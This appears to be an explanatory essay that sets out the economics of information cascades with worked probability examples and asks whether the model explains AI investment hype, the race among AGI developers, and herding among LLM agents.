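# Do information cascade models fit AI hype, AI races and AI agents?

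## What an information cascade is and what the model assumes

An information cascade occurs when earlier choices outweigh a person's own evidence, so she does best to make the same choice whatever that evidence suggests. Later observers then learn nothing new from her choice. Everyone in the model reasons correctly, but the crowd can still settle on the wrong answer. Two economics papers introduced the idea separately in 1992, and economists have since applied it to surgical fads, momentum in American presidential primaries and the refusal of good donor kidneys.

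Commentators and researchers now tell similar stories about AI, in three versions. In one, investors and firms move into AI by copying one another. Hanna and Muldowney (2025), in *If Your Favorite Company Jumped for AI, Would You Jump Too?*, took a Financial Times analysis of company filings as proof that firms adopt AI because other firms have, whether or not it helps the business. Hoffman (2026), in *AI turns Wall Street into a herd*, saw similar behavior among financiers, who are normally rewarded for finding ways to make money that others aren't using.

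In a second version, the developers of the most advanced models copy one another into a race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint. It is far from obvious that "copying" is the right word for their situation.

The third version concerns LLM agents, which are large language models set up to make choices or carry out tasks, often after seeing what other agents did. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reported that large populations of these agents converge on options that were popular early. They cited both 1992 papers as background.

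AI hype, AI races and AI agents could all involve parties doing the same thing at the same time. The cascade model covers only one reason for acting alike, and that reason applies only under certain conditions.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch built the simplest version of the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). They later gave the decision-makers names in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey written with Omer Tamuz.

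Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. People decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each gains only if her choice is right. Before choosing, each person receives a private signal, which is evidence that only she sees. The signal is either high, suggesting that the technology is worth adopting, or low, suggesting that it isn't. It is correct with probability p, which is above one half and is set to 0.7 in this example. Each person also sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

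Ann chooses first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can work out what it was from her choice. Suppose she adopts.

Bob now knows that Ann had a high signal. If his is high too, he adopts. If his is low, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees two adoptions. She knows Ann's signal was high, and Bob's probably was, though he may have had a low one and adopted after a coin toss. If the technology is good, two opening adoptions happen with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. If it is bad, they happen with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. So before she looks at her own signal, Carol should put the chance that the technology is good at 0.595 / 0.79, or about 0.75. A low signal reduces that to about 0.57, which is still above one half, so she adopts whichever signal she gets. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing from her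 choice. He faces the same problem she did, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had chosen differently, Carol would have inferred that their signals cancelled out and relied on her own signal, as Ann did. Only the difference between the numbers of adopters and rejecters therefore matters, and a lead of two in either direction starts a cascade. At p = 0.7, the first two movers start one 79 per cent of the time, and after ten movers only about four sequences in ten thousand have not produced a cascade.

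How often is the cascade the right one? Each fresh pair of movers starts a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2 and starts nothing with probability p(1 − p), in which case the next pair tries again. Dividing the first number by the chance that a pair settles the matter gives

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this comes to about 0.75. The thousandth person in line, who can see 999 choices, does only about five percentage points better than Ann, who had nobody to learn from and was right 70 per cent of the time. If people could see one another's signals instead, the majority view among 25 of them would be right about 98 per cent of the time, and the figure would approach certainty as the line grew. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that watching choices alone never gives half of the improvement that pooling signals would bring. At p = 0.7 it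 gives less than a fifth, and with very noisy signals almost none.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the same result independently and illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people must choose between them, and prior opinion favours A very slightly, 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes there. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she falls back on the prior and also goes to A. She would have done so with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of everyone after, and all hundred eat at A even though their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

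Had the second diner simply followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B and so would everyone else. Banerjee's name for this cost is the "herd externality". She is right to ignore her evidence, and by ignoring it she withholds it from everybody behind her. (His formal model differs in its details: there is a whole line of options, only one of them is correct, and a near miss pays nothing.)

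### What the model assumes

The result rests on eight assumptions. Some are explicit in the 1992 papers and others sit inside the arithmetic.

1. Moves come in sequence. Carol has to see what Ann and Bob did before she chooses. A perfect queue is not necessary, and in the simple model a running total of adoptions and rejections serves as well as the full history.

2. Actions are coarse. A coarse action is a choice among few options, such as invest or do not invest, which hides how strongly the chooser believes in it. Bob's coin toss and Bob's firm conviction look identical from outside. If people chose an amount on a continuous scale, the amount would normally give their evidence away, a difficulty that Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, discuss along with the effect of market prices.

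3. Reasons stay hidden. Brown (2026), in *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights*, gives the case of a transplant patient who is fifteenth in the queue for a kidney. Her doctors know that fourteen other teams declined the organ. They do not know whether the organ was bad or the earlier patients were too ill for surgery, and one phone call might settle it.

4. There is a common prior: everyone starts from the same probabilities and knows that the others do. Bob can read Ann's signal off her choice only because he knows how the question looked to her beforehand. If Ann were an enthusiast who would have adopted on any evidence, her adoption should count for nothing with him.

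5. Signals are independent and come from outside the process. If Ann and Bob had both relied on the same analyst's report, Carol would be counting one piece of evidence twice. Nor can the evidence be a by-product of earlier adoptions, as excited press coverage might be.

6. Payoffs do not depend on what others choose. Carol gains as much from a good technology if she is its only user as if she is the millionth. Where this fails, economists speak of a payoff externality: an effect of one party's action on what another gains from its own action, apart from any information the action conveys.

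7. Nobody tries to mislead. In the simple model this follows from the previous assumption, since Ann gains nothing from what Bob does and so has no motive to fake a choice for his benefit. A company that wants customers or investors to follow it does have one.

8. Everyone updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows that the others do. This demands more than it may seem to. Carol has to allow for Bob's coin, and Dan has to realise that Carol's adoption is empty. A person who took every adoption as fresh evidence would grow surer as the line lengthened, which never happens to a Bayesian in a cascade.

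When an assumption fails, the crowd does not necessarily do better. If people can see each other's reasons, or if their actions are finely graded, they learn more of each other's private evidence and the crowd tends towards the truth. But if people unknowingly rely on the same sources or count the same evidence twice, they can be just as wrong as in a cascade and much more confident. One modest piece of contrary news, which can end a cascade, may then have no effect.

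### How to recognise one

The first sign of a cascade follows from its definition: people's actions do not depend on their private signals. This sign is the hardest to check because outsiders rarely see those signals. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had to run an experiment and elicit their subjects' beliefs to tell cascades from herd behavior.

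A second sign is that the public belief stops changing. The public belief is the probability an outside observer would assign after seeing only the actions taken so far. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when Ann adopts and to 0.75 when Bob does, then stays there however many more people adopt.

The outcome of a cascade also depends on the order of the early signals. If the first four are high, high, low, low, everyone adopts, but if they are low, low, high, high, everyone rejects.

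Cascades are also fragile, meaning they tend to break when a small amount of new public information arrives. Suppose a thousand people have adopted, and someone publishes an unfavourable test that is no more reliable than one person's private signal. The public belief drops from 0.75 to 0.57. If the next person's own signal is low, she now puts the chance that the technology is good at about 0.36 and rejects it, so choices again reveal private signals. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public signal slightly weaker than a private one is enough to break a cascade, because the news has to offset only the last informative choice, however many people have since copied it. They also calculated that, with p = 0.75, the thousandth mover is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time when no public signals arrive, 86 per cent when an average of one arrives along the way, and 98 per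 cent when an average of ten do.

Outside the laboratory, fragility is probably the most useful of these signs. Order dependence is weak evidence of a cascade, because crowds held together by punishment, payoff externalities or a desire to fit in also depend on their early history. But those crowds become harder to overturn as they grow, whereas a cascade is no harder to overturn after a million adoptions than after two. A single collapse still proves little, since any crowd can tip if it was already close to switching or if the news is very bad. Stronger evidence would be a large, long-standing consensus that collapses in response to a small piece of contrary information.

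### What a cascade is not

A herd is a run of identical actions from some point on, whatever its cause. Most cascades produce herds, but many herds form without a cascade. If everyone in Ann's line could see everyone else's signals, they would eventually all make the same choice because the combined signals would reveal the right answer. A thousand firms that buy the same AI tool after the same convincing demonstration are also a herd, though none of them has ignored its own information. When a headline mentions a Wall Street herd, it is unclear whether the writer means a cascade.

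Carol goes along with the crowd because she thinks it is probably right. People who conform for approval don't need any evidence. They may go along because others punish dissent or because they enjoy belonging, even while privately sure that the crowd is wrong.

Copying others to protect a reputation is also different from a cascade. In a model that Scharfstein and Stein published in 1990, managers copy other managers to convince an employer that they are able. Banerjee contrasts this with his own model, in which decision makers keep everything their choices earn and so have no one to impress. The distinction matters for professional investors, who manage other people's money, so *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews reputational effects, payoff effects and cascades separately.

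Fear of falling behind is the motive that writers on AI most easily mistake for a cascade. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation in which language models play firms deciding whether to adopt AI, labels one case "informational cascade pressure". The firm, a cautious financial company, adopts because so many others have that "we are falling behind competitors if we wait longer". Its decision rests on its rivals' position and hardly at all on whether the technology works, so a firm with perfect knowledge of the technology might feel the same pressure. This pressure is a payoff externality, and *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, accordingly models the AI boom as a contest, in which all rivals spend resources competing but only one or a few win the prize.

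The same working paper also warns that stress in one AI firm could "cascade" to others. This is financial contagion, in which losses spread through debts and shareholdings. A lender can fail this way without having inferred anything from anyone's choices. Network researchers use the word in another sense. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses "information cascade" to mean the spread of a post from one agent to the next as each decides whether to share it. A post can spread widely or narrowly without any agent setting aside its own evidence.

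## Theory: what survives when information is rich, shared or manipulated

The simple model leaves out most of what helps people learn from one another and most of what misleads them. Economists have spent three decades adding these factors to it, usually one at a time. Some of the changes eliminate cascades, while others leave the crowd wrong in a way that is harder to undo than a cascade.

### Choices that show how strongly people believe

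Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn how much to spend on the new technology, and each does best to spend in proportion to the chance that it is good. With p = 0.7, Ann spends 0.7 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one. If she spends 0.7, Bob spends 0.845 after a high signal and 0.5 after a low one. Carol can infer both signals from the two amounts, and each later person can infer all the earlier signals. Even a small change in a person's evidence slightly changes how much they spend, so a cascade never starts.

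*On the Convergence of Informational Cascades* (Lee, 1993) shows that whether wrong cascades can occur depends on whether there are gaps between the options. They can always occur when people choose among separate options, or among continuous ranges with gaps between them. Bikhchandani and colleagues add some exceptions for choices without gaps. For example, a continuous choice still hides information if payoffs are flat over part of the range, since nobody there has a reason to adjust.

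Adding one more option doesn't necessarily help either. In an example from their survey, the truth is either 0 or 1, and people lose the square of the distance between their choice and the truth. When 0 and 1 are the only options, Ann follows her signal and expects to lose 0.3. If she can also choose one half, she does so whatever her signal, because she then loses only 0.25. Everyone after her does the same. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, everyone chooses at or near the middle even with 49 options.

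AI spending can vary by small amounts, but an observer can infer a firm's beliefs from its AI budget only if she knows what the firm would have spent on different evidence, which depends on its cash, costs and customers. Some decisions are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a data centre. Firms that spend nothing look the same whether they mildly doubt AI's value or firmly reject it. A cascade is therefore a more plausible explanation for the decision to enter AI than for the decision to spend a little more on it.

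### Prices that move

Share prices also undermine cascades. Suppose a share is worth 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is bad, and its price equals the public belief that the technology is good. Ann buys, and the price rises to 0.7. If Bob's signal is low, he values the share at 0.5 and sells. If his signal is high, he values it at 0.845 and buys. Bob has no reason to copy Ann because the price already reflects what she knew.

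*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that no cascade begins, and the price converges on the true value, in a market with competing dealers and some "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value. If a cascade began, trades would carry no information, so dealers would buy and sell at a single price equal to the public belief. But at that price anyone with a high signal would want to buy and anyone with a low signal would want to sell, so trades would carry information, contradicting the assumption that a cascade had begun.

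Herding returns when dealers are unsure whether there is any news. Suppose some traders know that something has happened to a company but have only imperfect signals of whether it is good or bad, while dealers suspect that nothing has happened. The dealers treat a run of purchases as mostly noise and raise the price slowly. An informed trader reads more into the same purchases, so she may buy even though her own signal suggests the news is bad. This is a herd but not a cascade, because a trader who knew there was no news would act differently. Dealers allow for the herding, so prices need not go wrong. But if dealers are also unsure how good the traders' information is, prices can be badly wrong for a while.

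AI shares seem prone to this kind of uncertainty, because a burst of buying might reflect private knowledge of a new model or no private knowledge at all.

Other changes to the market bring back true cascades. When trading is costly, a trader's signal eventually becomes worth less than the cost of acting on it, and everyone stops trading. Buying cascades can also occur in illiquid assets that different owners value differently, such as private companies or controlling stakes. The price argument is therefore strongest for listed shares and weaker for stakes in private AI companies. It hardly applies to a firm choosing an AI tool, because the subscription price doesn't rise each time another firm signs up.

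### Strong signals and slow learning

Everyone in Ann's line has evidence of the same modest strength. In 2000, Smith and Sørensen let the strength vary and proved that the crowd is certain to reach the truth in the long run if and only if signals are unbounded. This means there is always a chance that someone will receive evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd, however large it is. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move a belief. For example, if no signal ever favours one answer by more than three to one, then nobody's signal can change her choice once the earlier choices favour adoption by more than three to one.

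With unbounded signals, each person who follows the majority still reveals a little information, because she could have chosen differently. Someone who goes against the majority reveals a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a restaurant that two tourists have chosen and a third diner has rejected. The third diner is probably a local, so the next tourist should follow her and ignore the majority.

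The theorem is hard to apply in practice because no data set can show whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or does not exist. Even when the crowd is certain to reach the truth, the expected wait until the last mistake can be infinite. In an intermediate case, the limit cascade, private evidence always has some influence on choices, but that influence shrinks so fast that the public belief never approaches certainty and may settle on the wrong side. To an outsider, all of these cases look like a long run of agreement. Even if an AI laboratory somewhere has decisive private test results, the rest of the industry could still spend years in something that resembles a cascade.

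So far signals have been free, but if Bob has to pay even a little for his, he won't buy it. After seeing Ann adopt, he puts the chance that the technology is good at 0.7. A low signal would only make him indifferent, so buying one could never improve his choice. Carol reasons the same way, and the whole line copies Ann. Even a small cost of gathering evidence stops the crowd from reaching the truth, both when signals are unbounded and when choices are continuous. This is probably the best theoretical argument for cascades in corporate AI adoption, where a firm must run its own trial to find out whether a tool suits it but can copy a competitor for free.

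### Waiting, moving again and seeing results

Investors, unlike Ann, can choose when to move. In Zhang's (1997) model, people know how accurate their own signals are but not how accurate other people's are. Those with the best information gain least from waiting. Everyone holds back until the best-informed person acts, and then the rest follow at once, so a single signal decides the outcome. Chamley and Gale (1994) found that investment can also collapse because people read one another's hesitation as bad news. A sudden rush into AI would fit Zhang's model, but by itself it would be weak evidence of a cascade, since choices also cluster in Gul and Lundholm's (1995) model, which has no cascades.

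Firms and AI agents also move more than once, which makes escape from a cascade possible, though not necessarily likely. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2026) studies a model in which each player gets one private signal and everybody acts repeatedly in full view of the others. It proves that when players are numerous and patient, two outcomes are both possible in equilibrium. In one, a few "bellwethers" act on their signals even when this lowers their payoffs at first, because they may shift beliefs far enough for the others to start acting on theirs. Everyone then does nearly as well as if all the signals were public. The other outcome occurs when players ignore their signals because using them would delay the moment when others reveal theirs, and each player ends up doing little better than she would alone.

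The players in that model never see how their choices turn out. When people see results, they can abandon an option that fails, but they learn only about options that somebody has tried. In an example from the 2021 survey, one option yields either 1 or −1, and the other yields either 2 or −2. If the first yields 1, everyone may stay with it for good and never discover whether the second yields 2. Good results from one way of building AI are similarly weak evidence about approaches that nobody has funded.

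Published benchmarks are public signals, and an early one can make the crowd less accurate. Suppose that before Ann moves, everyone sees a test of the technology that is right 71 per cent of the time. Ann's own signal is slightly weaker, so she follows the test, and so does everyone after her. The crowd is then right 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent without the test. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the principle of countervailing adjustment, in which better information leads people to give up their own signals sooner. A very accurate test still helps, and so does a modestly accurate one that arrives after a cascade has formed.

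### Enthusiasts, promoters and sellers

Bob learns little from Ann's adoption if she may be an enthusiast, and differences in taste cause the same problem. In an extreme case from the survey, half the population wants to match the truth, the other half wants to do the opposite, and nobody can tell who is who. Each choice is then equally likely whatever the truth is, so nobody learns from anyone else. Milder differences in taste can help. If tastes vary widely and smoothly, someone is always so close to indifference that her signal decides her choice. But observers have to know how tastes are distributed. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) showed that even a tiny error about this can compound until people are almost certain of one answer regardless of the truth.

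The effect of promoters is simpler to calculate. In *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, Poojary and Berry (2020) added promoters who adopt regardless of the evidence, to influence those who come later. Everyone in the model knows how common promoters are but cannot identify them. An undecided person follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin.

Let p = 0.7 and let half of the movers be promoters. Before any cascade starts, the chances of seeing an adoption are

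P(adoption if good) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

P(adoption if bad) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

An adoption therefore favours "good" by 0.85 to 0.65, or odds of 1.31. If everyone were honest, the odds would be 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. A person ignores her own low signal only when the public odds are above 2.33. Two adoptions are enough if everyone is honest. With promoters present, three adoptions give odds of only 1.31³ = 2.24, so a cascade needs four, which give 2.92. A rejection keeps its full weight because promoters never reject, so one rejection is enough to cancel three adoptions.

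Without promoters, a bad product ends in an adoption cascade about 15.5 per cent of the time. A tiny number of promoters reduces this to about 13.8 per cent, because observers start to discount adoptions. Larger numbers raise the chance, but it drops suddenly whenever observers begin to demand one more adoption before copying others. For instance, it falls from about 37 per cent to 21 as the promoters' share passes 31 per cent. It is about 27 per cent when half of the movers are promoters, according to Poojary and Berry's formulas. Large-scale promotion therefore usually works, even on observers who allow for it perfectly, but adding promoters can sometimes make a cascade less likely. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, added committed sceptics, who always reject, and found that they generally make a wrong buying cascade less likely.

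Observers who don't know about the promoters do much worse. After two adoptions, an observer who assumes everyone is honest puts the chance that the product is good at 0.845, but the correct figure is 0.63. She then adopts regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone after her. If half of the movers are promoters, a bad product gets two opening adoptions 42 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if everyone is honest. A company that sells AI tools has good reason to announce that it uses them, whatever it privately thinks of them, so an investor who treats such announcements as ordinary adoptions makes the same mistake as these observers.

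Bohren (2016) studied a related misjudgement, in which people are wrong about how many of their predecessors could see earlier choices. If they greatly underestimate the number, they mistake copying for independent evidence and grow ever more confident, sometimes in the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, their beliefs swing back and forth for ever. If they are roughly right, they learn the truth. Because confidence keeps growing in the first case, an AI boom that survives bad news could still rest on people mistaking copying for independent evidence.

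Sellers can also start cascades through price. Welch analysed this in 1992 for a seller who must charge everyone the same price. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and each buyer's signal is right 60 per cent of the time. At a price of 0.4, the first buyer buys even if her signal is low, and so does everyone after her. At 0.5, a couple of early refusals can end sales. A buying cascade then starts only about 66 per cent of the time, and with a long line of buyers the seller earns about 0.33 per person instead of 0.40. The lower price is more profitable, but the sales it brings contain no information about quality. User numbers for an AI product would also contain no information about its quality if it were so cheap that even doubters adopted it.

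### When many people consult the same AI

AI can also be the source of people's evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models readers who judge news stories one after another, each seeing the same AI verdict on whether the story is true. If the AI is at least as accurate as a reader's own impression, the first reader follows it and so does everyone else, so even a thousand matching judgments contain no evidence beyond the AI's verdict. If the AI is less accurate, readers can still overturn its verdict, even when it is right. In data from an earlier experiment, the average reader gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but the same weight as the judgments of three to six other readers. Most readers would not have cascaded on the AI's verdict alone, though a minority would have.

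*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models a harder case in which only some people consult the AI and nobody can see who they are. The AI produces one signal at the start, which all its users receive, while everyone else gets an independent signal. Observers see only choices, so they have to infer both whether the technology is good and what the AI's signal was.

Suppose half the population uses an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as each person's own signal. Ann and Bob both adopt. If their signals were certain to be independent, the public belief would be 0.845. But they may both have asked the AI, in which case their two choices reflect only one signal, and allowing for this lowers the belief to 0.79. Wang calls this the echo-discount effect. It can help the group, because people who find agreement less persuasive keep using their own signals for longer.

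The opposing effect is echo-herding. A shared signal makes people agree more often, including on the wrong answer. In the same example, the first two people are both wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if their signals are independent. The discount is too small to offset this. Even with a low signal, Carol puts the chance that the technology is good at about 0.62, and adopts.

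Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is less accurate than people's own signals, its users defer to the crowd sooner than others do, and their choices never reveal the AI's signal. Wrong cascades are then more likely than without AI if over half of the population uses it. When few people use it, the result depends on whether undecided people follow their own signals or toss a coin, so it is not a solid basis for further conclusions.

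If the AI is more accurate than people's own signals, one opening adoption leads every independent person to adopt, because the first adopter may have been following the AI. AI users keep following the AI's signal. The first AI user whose signal disagrees with the run of adoptions breaks it, however long it is, and so reveals the AI's signal to everyone. When private signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI is right more than about 84.5 per cent of the time, everyone who chooses later follows that signal, so the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI. The number of AI users affects only how soon this happens, and other people's evidence doesn't make the group more accurate.

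Between those two levels of accuracy, a better AI can make the group's choices worse. The AI's signal is not decisive, so independent signals still count until enough further choices agree with it. A slight improvement in the AI can reduce the number of agreeing choices needed by one. The group then stops using private evidence sooner, and this loss can outweigh the gain from the better AI. In Wang's example, with a tenth of the population using the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps twice as the AI improves, once by about three percentage points and once by about four. After each jump, the AI must become roughly four or five percentage points more accurate before that chance falls back to its earlier level.

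Wang's AI brings in outside evidence, whereas *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI that forms its signal from the population's current beliefs and feeds it back to the population. The AI may give more weight to groups that produce more content. A person who treats its signal as independent evidence counts her neighbours' opinions twice, and perhaps her own as well.

A group of LLM agents built on one model is much like a population in which everyone consults the same AI. Agents that receive different documents each have some evidence of their own. But if the model tends to misread certain kinds of documents, all the agents are liable to make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't correct it.

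## Evidence from AI investment and the race between developers

AI investment could be a cascade partly because nobody yet knows how much money AI will earn. When a large technology company commits to a new data centre, its rivals soon hear about it, but they don't see the customer demand, test results or forecasts behind the decision. An executive whose own AI projects have disappointed her might see four well-informed competitors each commit billions, reasonably think they know something she doesn't, and decide to build too. The next firm sees five commitments and can't tell that the fifth adds no evidence because it was based on the other four.

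AI investment fits several assumptions of the cascade model fairly well. Companies decide in sequence, building a data centre is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and companies don't share their reasons for building one.

But the executive may build only because she fears losing customers to her competitors, whatever she thinks of their judgement. Learning and competition can lead to the same announcements, so a list of announcements can't show which of the two caused them.

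### When rivals' choices change the payoff

A small change to the example of Ann and Bob shows why the difference matters. Treat them as firms, and let d be the adopters' lead, meaning the number of firms that have adopted minus the number that have rejected. Let e be the strength of the payoff externality. A firm that adopts gets 1 if adoption is right, plus e × d. A firm that rejects gets 1 if rejection is right, minus e × d. If a firm puts the chance that adoption is right at q, it adopts when

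q + ed > (1 − q) − ed, which simplifies to q > ½ − ed.

When e = 0, this is the original model. Now suppose e = 0.1 and adopters lead by six. A firm that knows adoption is wrong gets 0.6 if it adopts and 0.4 if it rejects, so it adopts.

The line reaches that point quickly. Ann has a high signal and adopts. Bob's low signal leaves him at q = 0.5, but he now needs only 0.4, so he adopts without tossing a coin. Everyone after him adopts too, so the crowd is right only as often as Ann, 70 per cent of the time, and the public belief stays at 0.7.

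At first, news can still change the outcome. A firm that learned adoption was wrong would reject while the lead is four or less, be indifferent at five, and adopt anyway from six onwards. Weaker news stops changing the outcome sooner. An unfavourable public test, as reliable as one private signal, lowers the public belief to 0.5, and a firm that also has a low signal of its own puts the chance that adoption is right at 0.3. That firm would reject in a pure cascade, but with a lead of three it needs a chance of only 0.2, so it adopts.

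Revealing the truth therefore breaks a cascade of any length, but it doesn't break this kind of lock-in. A joint move would, because if rejecters led by six instead, a firm that correctly rejected would get 1.6. AI laboratories are asking for a joint move when they ask governments to slow everyone down at once.

### Over-investment without a cascade

In this example a growing lead always makes adoption more attractive, but in some contests each firm's spending reduces what the others can expect to win. In a textbook version, firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two firms will each spend 25, while four will each spend 18.75, which raises the total from 50 to 75. The firms all know what the prize is worth and learn nothing from each other. They spend so much because each firm gains partly at its rivals' expense.

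Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul applied contest theory to the AI boom in *The AI investment race*. Firms in the model compete over time for a few dominant positions, and they invest more than the technology's benefits to society would justify. Starting early gives them an advantage, so they hurry to invest. They fund this partly with debt and partly through circular stakes, such as when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised hardware that few others can use, which drives down its price and deepens the losses.

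Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Under conservative assumptions, investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level. It rises to about three times that level where demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy little extra AI when the price falls. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. Only a strong gain in productivity can sustain the boom.

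The figure of 1.5 comes from a model that assumes a contest from the start, so it doesn't directly measure wasted money or show that a contest caused the boom. The model does show that a contest is enough to produce over-investment, so over-investment alone is no evidence of a cascade. A contest and a cascade could still occur together. In a report that Fortune (2026) described, economists at the Bank for International Settlements warned that competing firms might over-commit to projects with "still uncertain returns". Firms that are unsure how large the prize is may well judge it by their rivals' spending, overestimate it, and then compete too hard for it.

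*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

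Dziuda explained in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would make every firm lose 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 20. If it joins, it also gets a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 40, so it expects to lose only 10, leaving aside any extra risk that its entry creates. It therefore joins, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. Every firm in this example already judges the danger correctly, so telling them about it again would not change their decisions.

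### Do developers think the crowd is right?

Carol thinks the crowd is probably right, but some prominent people in AI development say their own crowd is wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, Axios reported in September 2026. Leo Gao, a researcher at the same company, said that developers had to coordinate to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back.

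Statements like these are some evidence against the cascade reading of the race, because a developer that keeps racing while its own staff call the race a mistake looks more like the firm with a lead of six than like Carol. They aren't conclusive, since a company may have commercial or political reasons to sound worried, and individual researchers don't set its strategy.

But the fact that developers are all racing doesn't show that racing is in their interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't tell which from the other cities' haste, and if the horses are full of soldiers, it gains nothing by getting its horse inside first. In terms of the model above, rivals' behaviour doesn't show how large e is, or even whether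 it is positive.

Grace doesn't discuss cascades, but one could occur in her analogy. A city that takes its neighbours' haste as a sign of treasure is learning from their actions, perhaps wrongly. AI developers may similarly have picked up from one another the belief that AGI is close, or that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. Competition would then explain their hurry, but their belief in the prize would come from a cascade. Testing this would require knowing what each developer believed before it saw the others act, which developers seldom publish.

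### Adoption by ordinary firms

Most firms that buy AI tools aren't trying to build AGI, so a cascade is more plausible among them. There is little evidence so far about their motives.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, the simulation that labelled a firm's fear of falling behind competitors a cascade, also tested peer influence. A language model made decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 simulated days. In all three runs, a firm's score for adopting AI rose with the share of its visible neighbours that already used AI, after the researchers controlled for factors such as the firm's inertia and dependence on AI.

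Competition, fashion or ordinary learning in which firms still use their own evidence would also produce that result. To test for a cascade, researchers would change a firm's private evidence and check whether its choice stayed the same. The simulated firms seem to respond to their own circumstances, since their traits and industries account for about a fifth of the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the day and the run.

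The fear of competitors is odd in this setting because the paper's formula for a firm's operating cash adds up its ordinary profit and its own gains and losses from AI, with no separate term for what rivals do. The firms may therefore have little to fear from falling behind. If so, the fear probably comes from the business writing the language model was trained on.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies real firms' accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. Among listed American companies, adopters tend to be larger and more valuable than non-adopters, and they spend proportionately more on research and administration. This could be because large firms are better at judging AI for themselves, or because they have more to lose to a rival that uses it well.

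Firms' use of AI after adopting it is more informative. ChatGPT Enterprise's text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025. By then, these firms could judge the tool from their own experience. If they had bought a useless tool because other firms had bought it, many would probably have left it unused.

This evidence counts against the claim that firms adopted AI only because others had, and that it doesn't help them. It isn't strong evidence against a cascade, since a cascade can lead to the right choice and its members only later learn that it was right. Heavy use doesn't show that firms profit from AI, and some managers may order their staff to use it. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, though they had access to records that outsiders lack.

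Neither study compares how firms respond to direct competitors with how they respond to similar firms in other markets. If firms copied both groups equally, learning would be the better explanation, because firms in other markets can't take their customers. If they copied only direct competitors, fear of losing business would be the more likely explanation.

### Bubbles and falling shares

*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an index of bubble warnings built by economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge. They used language models to examine about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*, and scored those about financial markets for signs of speculation. They then used the scores in three statistical models to estimate the probability of a bubble. The estimates for AI were as high as 97 per cent for September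 2026, compared with 94 per cent before the dotcom crash.

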